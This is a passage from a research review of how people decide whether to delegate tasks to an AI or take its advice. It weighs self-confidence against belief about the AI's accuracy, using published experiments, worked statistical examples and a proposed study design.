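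| Truss design | Advice-taking | Confidence in oneself and in the AI | Both matter, in opposite directions |
| Fact-checking | Advice-taking | Stated probabilities, with and without the AI's estimate | People overrate their own evidence and use the AI's about right |
| Event planning: requests | Choice before seeing the advice | One rating of oneself, two of the AI | Both matter about equally |
| Event planning: use of advice | Advice-taking | The same ratings | Both matter, with self-confidence slightly but not clearly ahead |
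| Quiz: muting | Delegation | The AI's recent record | Recent accuracy is the strongest predictor |
| Quiz: bonus questions | Advice-taking | Answers before and after seeing the AI's | Players keep wrong answers more often than they give up right ones |

### Does seeing the answer make the difference?

The results that favour self-confidence all come from advice-taking, while belief about the AI's accuracy had its strongest results in delegation. This difference makes sense because people taking advice can inspect the AI's answer, so they have less need for a general opinion of the AI.

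Suppose a chess player thinks her own move has a 60 per cent chance of being good. If she had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's move, she would refuse if she believed 50 per cent of its moves were good and agree if she believed 70 per cent were. But suppose she can see the move first, and can tell good moves from bad ones 90 per cent of the time. A move that looks good to her then has a 90 per cent chance of being good if she holds the first belief and 95 per cent if she holds the second. For a move that looks bad, the chances are 10 and 21 per cent. With either belief, she accepts moves that look good and rejects those that look bad, so her belief no longer affects her choice.

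Her confidence in her own move also matters less, since any level between 21 and 90 per cent would lead to the same choices. But self-confidence also affects how far she trusts her inspection. If she thinks that she reads the board correctly only 55 per cent of the time and that the AI's moves are good 70 per cent of the time, a move that looks bad to her still has a 66 per cent chance of being good, so she will probably accept it. Chong and colleagues asked participants how good they were at making good moves, and the answers would reflect this doubt as well as doubt about the first move.

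Colombatto and colleagues found some support for this explanation. At the end of their experiment, participants rated their own planning ability and several qualities of AI systems. Some ratings predicted how often people had requested advice, but none clearly predicted how closely they had followed it. The researchers suggest that people decide how much to use advice by judging it in the moment. The evidence is only suggestive, because using the AI may have changed the ratings.

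A similar gap between general attitudes and behaviour appears in longer tasks. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent to build a model of which employees were likely to leave a company. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those with more data science expertise more often broke the problem down and steered the agent, while novices more often left important decisions to it. People working with an agent keep seeing its output and deciding what to do next, which gives them many chances to depart from an opinion they stated at the start. The results are consistent with a person's own skill playing a large role, but skill isn't the same as self-confidence, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

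The truss experiment is the main evidence against this explanation. The designers in that experiment also saw the AI's suggestions, but their confidence in the AI still affected whether they accepted them. Seeing the AI's answer probably reduces the influence of belief about its accuracy without removing it. The size of the reduction may depend on how easily people can judge the answer.

### How much there was to disagree about

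If users' confidence in an AI hardly varies, it can't explain much of the variation in their behaviour. Self-confidence will therefore tend to look more important in a study with one AI of steady accuracy and users of very different skill. This can't be the main reason for the chess result, because the adviser's accuracy moved between 20 and 80 per cent, a range as wide as the one in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Participants also had feedback that could show them the change. If anything, this should have made confidence in the AI look more important.

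Self-confidence may have varied widely too, since participants only had to know the rules of chess and could have ranged from beginners to strong players. The relevant variation is in people's ratings, and a wide range of AI accuracy doesn't guarantee a wide range of belief about it. In the truss study, for example, designers' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well.

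The explanation works better for the quiz. The 16 agents answered between 30 and 80 per cent of the questions correctly, while all the human players were experienced competitors, so teams had much more reason to distinguish between agents than between their own good and bad days. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted muting, but this may reflect the mixture of players more than how people weigh the two judgements.

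Variation in the AI's estimates doesn't explain the fact-checking result either. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's responses with the correct response to the same evidence. A wider range of AI estimates would make that comparison more precise, but it wouldn't turn a correct response into an error.

### What people could learn from feedback

In the chess experiment, a participant learned how good the AI's move was only when she played it. Leaving aside puzzles where both chose the same move, someone who accepted one suggestion in three would test the AI's moves about ten times in 30 puzzles and her own about 20 times. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants got more feedback on the AI than on themselves. If ratings based on less evidence are noisier, this difference would make self-confidence look more important in the chess experiment than in the one by Biswas and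 colleagues, which matches the results.

Belief about the AI can matter even without feedback, though. Colombatto and colleagues didn't tell people how good their plans or the AI's were, and confidence in the AI still predicted requests for advice as strongly as self-confidence did. Advice can also raise self-confidence when no negative feedback follows. In their second experiment, which randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. In the chess experiment, by contrast, negative feedback after bad advice made people doubt their own play.

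Credit for good joint results can be misplaced, just as blame for bad ones can. In Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection task, students with the better aid rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 if they received feedback and 3.2 if they didn't. The first figure was significantly above the average of 3.48 from when they had worked alone. The ratings were about decisions made with the aid, so the students with feedback had good reason to be more confident. A researcher who used their rating as a measure of confidence in their own ability would be crediting them with the aid's accuracy.

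Separate feedback on the person and the AI should prevent such confusion, but people who get it still favour their own answers. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their estimates. They learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Over three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and they relied on its advice more, but their final answers still stayed too close to their first estimates.

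People favoured their own estimates slightly more when the adviser was human. That counts against distrust of AI as the cause and fits the fact-checking result, in which people gave too much weight to what they already thought. But this preference doesn't prove that people were overconfident. People often stay close to any number they start from, even one they have no reason to believe, so writing down a first estimate may have been enough to keep them close to it.

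### Weights on judgements and mistakes in them

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Biswas and colleagues estimated how strongly delegation varies with people's stated self-confidence and with their stated belief about the AI's accuracy, while Agarwal and colleagues asked which of these judgements makes people underuse the AI. A person can give both judgements equal weight and still underuse the AI because one of them is wrong.

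A fact-checker might be right 65 per cent of the time but think she is right 85 per cent of the time, while correctly believing that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Comparing 85 with 80, she would keep the task, although handing it over would raise accuracy by 15 points. If every participant overrated herself by the same 20 points, a regression on their ratings would still find equal weights for self-confidence and belief about the AI's accuracy. The regression wouldn't reveal the mistake because it includes participants' ratings of their own accuracy but not their actual accuracy.

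The two methods can even give different weights for the same people. Let $c^*$ be the chance of being right that a person's evidence supports, and suppose that she overreacts to her evidence, so that her stated self-confidence is $c = 50 + 1.5\,(c^* - 50)$. Evidence that supports 70 per cent makes her say 80. If she then follows the comparison rule,

$$\text{log odds} = \frac{b - c - k}{s} = \frac{b - 1.5\,c^* + 25 - k}{s}.$$

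An analysis that uses her ratings, $b$ and $c$, finds equal weights, while one that uses the strength of her evidence, $c^*$, finds that her own side counts 1.5 times as much as the AI's. Biswas and colleagues' regression is the first kind of analysis. The rule Agarwal and colleagues estimated is closer to the second, although it describes how people combine evidence about a statement, not whether they delegate.

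This explains the conflict over fact-checking better than the other differences between the studies, but it doesn't explain the chess result. Chong and colleagues claimed that acceptance follows self-confidence and not confidence in the AI, which is a claim about the weight of each. Their result is more likely due to players being able to inspect each suggestion and getting little feedback on the ones they rejected. A significant result for self-confidence and none for confidence in the AI also wouldn't by itself show that self-confidence has more weight.

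Whether people misjudge themselves or the AI depends on the experiment as well as on the people in it. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants a calibrated estimate for each statement, which left them little room to misjudge the AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people were slow to revise their beliefs about an assistant that was often wrong, so mistakes about the AI were almost certainly common.

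Agarwal and colleagues' remedy for fact-checking is to let the AI alone classify the statements it is confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people, which doesn't require anyone to correct either judgement. They chose this division because people make errors when combining their own evidence with the AI's, and these errors matter most when the AI is confident. They attribute at least 7.7 per cent of people's wrong classifications to such errors. Under this arrangement, showing people the AI's estimates for the statements they still had to judge made almost no difference to accuracy.

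## Which experiments and models can separate the two?

When researchers only measure people's self-confidence and their beliefs about an AI's accuracy, something else may have shaped both those judgements and the choice to delegate. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one judgement for a randomly chosen group and seeing whether that group delegates more or less. However, it is hard to change one judgement without also changing the other.

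### Changing what people think of themselves

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on whether explaining an AI's reasoning helps people judge their own ability. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats and could delegate any of the predictions to an AI. Some agents, chosen at random, first saw charts of how features such as living space and year of construction affected the AI's predictions. The agents weren't told how accurate the AI was and didn't see its prediction for a flat before choosing. They also had to price the flats they delegated, so delegating saved no work.

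The second experiment followed nearly the same procedure with finance and insurance workers, who judged whether each of 30 loans had been repaid. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who saw explanations and those who didn't. For the loan experiment, it uses the ratings people gave for each loan, and the self-confidence figure is an average across easier and harder loans.

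| | Flats | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −10.5 | −5.6 |
| Belief about the AI | +4.9 (not significant) | −2.4 |
| Delegation | +13 | +5.6 |

The explanations lowered self-confidence that had been much too high. Without them, estate agents expected to price 54 per cent of flats to within 10 per cent of the listing price, but did so for only 11 per cent. Agents who saw explanations also delegated more effectively. The average error across all flats, whether the agent or the AI priced them, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000, although the AI alone would have had an average error of €114,000.

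The paper attributes these changes to better self-assessment, partly because belief about the AI's accuracy did not change significantly. But the difference in belief was 4.9 points ($p$ = 0.21), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3 to 13 points, so belief could have risen by more than self-confidence fell. Trust in the AI did rise significantly, by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

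In separate analyses, the paper attributes 23 per cent of the increase in delegation to better self-assessment and 31 per cent to trust. The conclusion lists greater trust among the explanations ruled out, but that is true only for the improvement in how well agents delegated, not for the increase in how often they did so. The percentages depend on statistical assumptions, because randomising one treatment can't by itself show which of its effects changed people's choices.

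Suppose delegation rises by $w_c$ percentage points when self-confidence falls by one point, and by $w_b$ when belief rises by one point. If the explanations worked only through these two judgements, the experiment with flats gives

$$10.5\,w_c + 4.9\,w_b = 13.$$

If belief has no weight, $w_c$ is 1.24. If the two weights are equal, both are 0.84. The experiment with loans gives

$$5.6\,w_c - 2.4\,w_b = 5.6,$$

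so $w_c$ is 1.0 if belief has no weight and about 1.7 if the weights are equal. Ignoring belief could thus overstate the weight of self-confidence in one experiment and understate it in the other.

According to the paper's theory, people delegate mainly because they think their own ability is insufficient, not because they compare themselves with the AI, so $w_b$ should be close to zero. The experiments fit that theory, but they also fit the comparison rule, because neither was designed to change belief about the AI's accuracy.

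He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to correct people's self-assessment directly. They asked 249 people to answer logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that gave people the correct answers and explained their mistakes improved their self-assessment. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse.

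He and colleagues suggest that the second group came to feel superior to the AI. Under the comparison rule, this can happen even if the tutorial makes their view of themselves accurate. Suppose a woman is right 70 per cent of the time but thinks she is right 60 per cent of the time, and an AI is right 80 per cent of the time but she thinks it is right 65 per cent of the time. Her two mistakes cancel out, so she delegates, which is the best choice. If a tutorial corrects only her self-confidence, she compares 70 with 65 and keeps the task.

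The tutorial by He and colleagues doesn't isolate self-confidence, however, because it also taught people how to do the task and was designed to show them that the AI's advice could be wrong. It did not change their trust in the AI, but it may still have changed their belief about the AI's accuracy, since the two can change separately.

### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Feedback on a test can improve people's performance as well as their self-assessment. Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024), in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, looked for ways to change confidence alone. Their 14 participants saw two clouds of moving dots, judged which cloud's motion was closer to vertical and said whether they were sure. They then saw a partner's answer and could switch to it, so the study measured advice-taking rather than delegation.

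The researchers varied how uniformly the dots moved, and adjusted the task so that this would not affect accuracy. This changed confidence only on the hardest trials. They also described the partner as either a human or a machine, although both were computer programs with the same accuracy. Participants were sure of 63 per cent of their answers with the "human" and 59 per cent with the "machine", and their own accuracy did not change significantly. When the partner disagreed with them, they switched answers 35 per cent of the time with the "human" and 54 per cent with the "machine".

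The fall in confidence can explain only a little of that increase. Participants switched about 49 percentage points more often when they were unsure than when they were sure. Making them unsure on another 4 per cent of trials should therefore add about 2 points to the switching rate, but the rate rose by 19 points. Most of the rest probably came from a higher opinion of the machine. Dolan (2025) reports in *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* that Sanchez speculated that participants may have assumed the machine was better at the task. The label may therefore have changed belief about the machine's accuracy much more than self-confidence.

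*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes a more successful way of changing confidence alone. The researchers altered what 28 people saw, which raised their confidence by about a fifth of a standard deviation without measurably changing their accuracy. People whose confidence rose more also changed their minds less often ($r = -0.69$), but the researchers did not randomly assign the size of the rise, so these people may have differed in other ways. A delegation study could still use the technique if it checked whether items that feel easier to participants also make them expect the AI to be more accurate.

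### Two manipulations and two equations

If a manipulation almost always changes both judgements a little, researchers need at least two manipulations that change them in different proportions. Suppose one group receives feedback on its own score, a second receives information about the AI, and a third receives neither. The average changes relative to the third group, using invented numbers, are as follows.

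| | Self-confidence | Belief about the AI | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on own score | −12 | +2 | +7.2 |
| Information about the AI | −2 | +15 | +10 |

A simple analysis divides each change in delegation by the change in the judgement that the researcher wanted to alter. That gives a weight of $7.2/12 = 0.60$ for self-confidence and $10/15 \approx 0.67$ for belief. Both are too high, because each manipulation also changed the other judgement in a direction that encourages delegation. The full equations are

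$$12\,w_c + 2\,w_b = 7.2,$$

$$2\,w_c + 15\,w_b = 10.$$

Multiplying the second equation by six and subtracting the first leaves $88\,w_b = 52.8$, so $w_b = 0.60$. Putting this into the first equation gives $w_c = 0.50$. A one-point rise in belief therefore increases delegation by 0.6 percentage points, and a one-point fall in self-confidence increases it by 0.5.

Economists call this approach instrumental variables. It avoids much of the problem of noisy ratings, because random noise largely averages out across a group, but it relies on several assumptions.

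A linear model assumes that a point of self-confidence has the same effect at 40 as at 80. Delegation can't rise above 100 per cent, so this assumption fails for people who already delegate almost everything. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks that people delegate about half the time.

The manipulations must also leave the weights unchanged. Spitzer and Holstein's results cast doubt on this, because ratings of the AI had relatively more weight among participants who had seen how it performed. If information about an AI both changes people's belief about it and makes them give that belief more weight, the equations will combine the two effects.

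Finally, the manipulations must affect delegation only through the two judgements. Suppose a poor score also discourages people, so they delegate 2 points more just to avoid the task. Only 5.2 of the 7.2 points then come from their judgements. Solving the equations with 5.2 gives weights of 0.33 for self-confidence and 0.62 for belief. The original analysis would have overstated the weight of self-confidence by half because it included the 2 points caused by discouragement.

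A third manipulation can test these assumptions. Suppose practising on easy items raises self-confidence by 8 points and belief by 1. With weights of 0.50 and 0.60, delegation should change by $-8 \times 0.50 + 1 \times 0.60 = -3.4$ points. If delegation falls by 10 points instead, and chance can't explain the difference, at least one assumption is wrong.

### Measuring the control premium

The two equations also leave out the control premium, which Owens and colleagues measured by comparing students' bets with their stated probabilities. In the 2014 version of their paper, they report that the students would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions if they had cared only about money and acted on their stated probabilities. They did so in 64.9 per cent. A researcher who saw only the bets could easily attribute the extra 8.5 percentage points to self-confidence. The average student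 was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings for control.

In their 2012 version, Owens and colleagues compared students' choices with those of people with accurate beliefs who wanted only to maximise their payoff. Students were 20 per cent more likely to choose to control their own payoff. Overconfidence explained part of this difference, but only a control premium could explain 34 per cent of it.

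Researchers can measure the premium for AI by varying what people earn for handing over a decision. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf offered people a menu of such payments, with and without information about the algorithm's performance. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm under some of the payment terms.

A menu of payments can't separate a preference for control from self-confidence unless researchers also know the person's beliefs. Suppose a participant earns £10 if she answers correctly herself. She thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the AI has a 70 per cent chance, and being in control is worth £1.50 to her. Keeping the task is therefore worth £7.50 to her, so she delegates only if a correct answer from the AI pays at least £10.71. A second participant gives the AI the same chance but himself 75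 per cent, and doesn't care about control. He requires the same payment, but researchers can tell the two apart by asking how likely each thinks they are to answer correctly.

Raising the stakes can also separate them. When a correct answer earns £10, whether it comes from the participant or the AI, both participants keep the task. At £20, delegating is worth £14 to each of them. Keeping the task is worth £13.50 to the first participant, so she delegates, and £15 to the second, who still keeps it. This test assumes that control is worth a fixed amount. If the first participant values control more when more money is at stake, she could keep the task at £20 too, just as the second participant does.

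### Models of how a decision develops

The comparison rule treats each choice separately. Process models describe how judgements change over time and lead to choices, so they can also use the order and timing of decisions, but they require more assumptions.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, treat automatic and manual control as competing options. In their model, operators update their beliefs about what the automation can do and what they can do themselves. Trust then moves gradually towards the first belief and self-confidence towards the second:

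$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n + \text{noise}.$$

Here $T_n$ is trust at step $n$, $B_n$ is the operator's belief about the automation's capability, and $s$ is how fast trust follows $B_n$. Self-confidence, $S_n$, has an equation of the same form. The operator's preference for automation is $T_n - S_n$, and she changes how she controls the plant only when her preference for the other mode of control passes a threshold.

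For example, let $s$ be 0.5 and the threshold 0.27, close to the values Gao and Lee used. An operator is using automation, with trust at 0.9 and self-confidence at 0.8. A fault then lowers her belief about the automation to 0.3. Ignoring noise, her trust falls to 0.6 at the next step, which makes her preference −0.2, so she keeps using the automation. At the following step her trust is 0.45 and her preference is −0.35, so she takes over. When the fault ends, her trust gradually returns to 0.9 and her preference to 0.1. That is still below the threshold, so she stays in manual control.

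An operator who never experienced the fault would have the same trust and self-confidence but would still be using automation. The difference arises because people tend to carry on with what they are already doing, which a regression on current ratings alone would not capture.

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant. It accounted for between 74 and 79 per cent of the variation in how much people used automation across four conditions. But they fitted some of the model's parameters to these same data, so the figures don't show how well it would predict new behaviour. In one condition, they found that removing the threshold, which represents reluctance to switch, reduced the fit from 79 to 6 per cent. Making trust and self-confidence follow beliefs without delay reduced it only to 77 per cent. The data therefore strongly support a reluctance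 to switch but provide little evidence about how quickly trust and self-confidence change.

The difference $T_n - S_n$ gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, so, like other difference scores, it can't show which matters more. Researchers could instead estimate the weights in $w_T T_n - w_S S_n$. They would still need ratings or randomised changes to set the scale of each judgement, because doubling an unobserved $T_n$ and halving $w_T$ would predict the same choices.

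In other models, trust and self-confidence affect each other. In the model by Williams and colleagues mentioned earlier, a person is always in one of a few hidden states, such as high trust with low self-confidence, and moves between them with certain probabilities. Researchers infer her probable state from what she does. To do this, they have to assume how many states there are and that people in the same state tend to behave alike. If they use only data on choices, they may also mislabel the states. For example, someone who refuses help because she enjoys the task could be placed in a state labeled "high self-confidence".

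In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) describe a model of automated driving that uses thresholds rather than a comparison. A driver uses the automation if her trust is above one threshold, if the risk she perceives is below another, or if her mental workload is above a third. They fitted the model separately to each of 16 people in a driving simulator, who reported all three at intersections. Trust, perceived risk or both determined when most participants used the automation, while workload did so for only one.

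This model has no term for self-confidence, so drivers' doubts about their own ability can affect its predictions only through the other ratings. The question about risk was "What is the current risk of an accident?", which doesn't separate the risk of letting the car drive from the risk of driving oneself. A driver who feels unable to handle a construction zone might report a high risk and want the automation to take over, but the model treats low risk as a reason to use the automation. Jeevanandam and Jain also assume that trust, risk and workload don't influence each other. However, they asked participants to rate their driving ability beforehand, so they could test whether adding self-confidence improves the predictions.

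Researchers can also infer reliance from how people combine their own answers with an AI's. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified blurred images with an AI's help. Using a statistical model, Tejeda and colleagues inferred that people were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation when they were unsure and the AI was highly confident. This finding is about the confidence the AI displayed for each image, which can differ from what a person believes about its accuracy.

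Decision times could help distinguish self-confidence from a preference for control. In the original decision field theory, a person's preference builds up until it reaches a threshold and she chooses. Suppose two people each keep 70 per cent of their tasks. One starts each decision leaning towards keeping the task because she likes control. The other starts neutral but tends to find reasons to think he will do better than the AI. In a simple model like this, she decides to keep a task faster than she decides to delegate one, while he takes about equally long to make either choice. But if her liking for control influences her throughout the decision and not just at the start, her decision times could look like his.

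### Separating ability from calibration

Researchers can't tell from someone's self-confidence alone whether it is justified. Caplin and colleagues measured ability and calibration separately, using 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, 732 participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate probabilities and gave no feedback.

They defined ability as the share of photographs for which a participant's probability was on the correct side of 50 per cent. They measured calibration by comparing this share with her average confidence. If she puts the probability that the person is over 21 at 80 per cent for one photograph and 30 per cent for another, she is 80 per cent confident that the first person is over 21 and 70 per cent confident that the second is not. Her average confidence for the two is 75 per cent. If her average across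 all the photographs is also 75 per cent and she is right about 65 per cent of them, she is overconfident by 10 points. A smaller gap in either direction means better calibration.

About two-thirds of participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers calculated each person's ability and calibration from the other half, so the AI's help couldn't affect either measure. They told the people who saw the AI's estimates that it was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated.

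The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 per cent. Among people with the same calibration, those whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less. Among people with the same ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. Less confident people lost out more when the AI was wrong, which is consistent with following it too readily. More confident people lost out more when it was right, which is consistent with following it too rarely.

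Caplin and colleagues randomised who received the AI's help but not who was well calibrated, so people with good calibration may have benefited more for another reason, such as being more careful. Counting against that explanation, people with better calibration were no more accurate among those who never saw the AI, once the researchers allowed for ability. The researchers also checked whether errors in measuring ability could have produced the effect of calibration, but correcting for those errors made the effect larger.

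This method needs many items per person. With 80 photographs and a true accuracy of 65 per cent, the standard error of a person's measured accuracy is about 5 points, so a perfectly calibrated person would often appear several points over- or underconfident. Most delegation studies use far fewer items.

The study examined advice-taking and did not measure how accurate people thought the AI was. In a delegation study, researchers could ask each person how likely she and the AI were to be correct, then compare those probabilities with their actual accuracy. This would show whether she had misjudged herself or the AI.

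### A design that combines these methods

An experiment could use grammar sentences and an AI that is clearly more accurate than people expect, which the researchers would establish in a pilot study. It would have six steps:

1. Participants judge 80 sentences alone and state the chance that each answer is right, with a bonus for accurate probabilities. This measures their ability and calibration.
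2. They make 20 choices about whether to delegate new sentences, which shows how much they delegate at the start.
3. The researchers tell a random half of participants how many of the first 80 sentences they got right. Separately, they show a random half how many of those sentences the AI got right. This creates four groups, including one that receives both kinds of information and one that receives neither.
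4. Participants see 60 more sentences. For each one, they answer a matched pair of questions about their own chance of being right and the AI's, and then choose whether to delegate. They receive no feedback and don't see the AI's answers. The researchers record how long each choice takes.
5. For some of these sentences, the researchers vary the payment for a correct answer from the AI, and for others they double both payments. These choices measure the control premium.
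6. Participants answer all 60 sentences themselves, including the ones they delegated, so delegating doesn't save them any work.

An additional group would make the same choices without giving ratings, to show whether asking for them changes behaviour.

The researchers would first estimate the weights from the randomised information, using two equations like those in the invented example. They would then fit an ordinary joint model to the ratings and choices of the people who received no information, and compare its predictions with the randomised results. If the predictions match the results, earlier regressions become more credible. If the joint model gives self-confidence a much larger weight, something correlated with self-confidence, such as a preference for control, has probably inflated that weight.

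Step 1 also checks the assumptions. An accurate score should lower self-confidence in overconfident people and raise it in underconfident people. If self-confidence affects delegation equally in both groups, the overconfident should then delegate more and the underconfident less, after adjusting for any changes in belief about the AI's accuracy. If both groups delegate more, feedback probably affects delegation in some other way, perhaps by making the task feel like a test.

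The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose that the two kinds of information change ratings by the amounts in the invented example, that these changes are known exactly, and that people's delegation rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers would then need about 3,400 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between the two weights. If the choices in step 2 have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them reduces this to about 1,700. Detecting a difference of 0.1, as in the invented example, would take nine times as many participants.

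Even the smaller sample could test the claim that people consider only their own ability. If the AI's record raised people's belief about its accuracy by 15 points and they gave that belief a weight of 0.6, delegation should rise by 9 points, but it should hardly change if they consider only their own ability.
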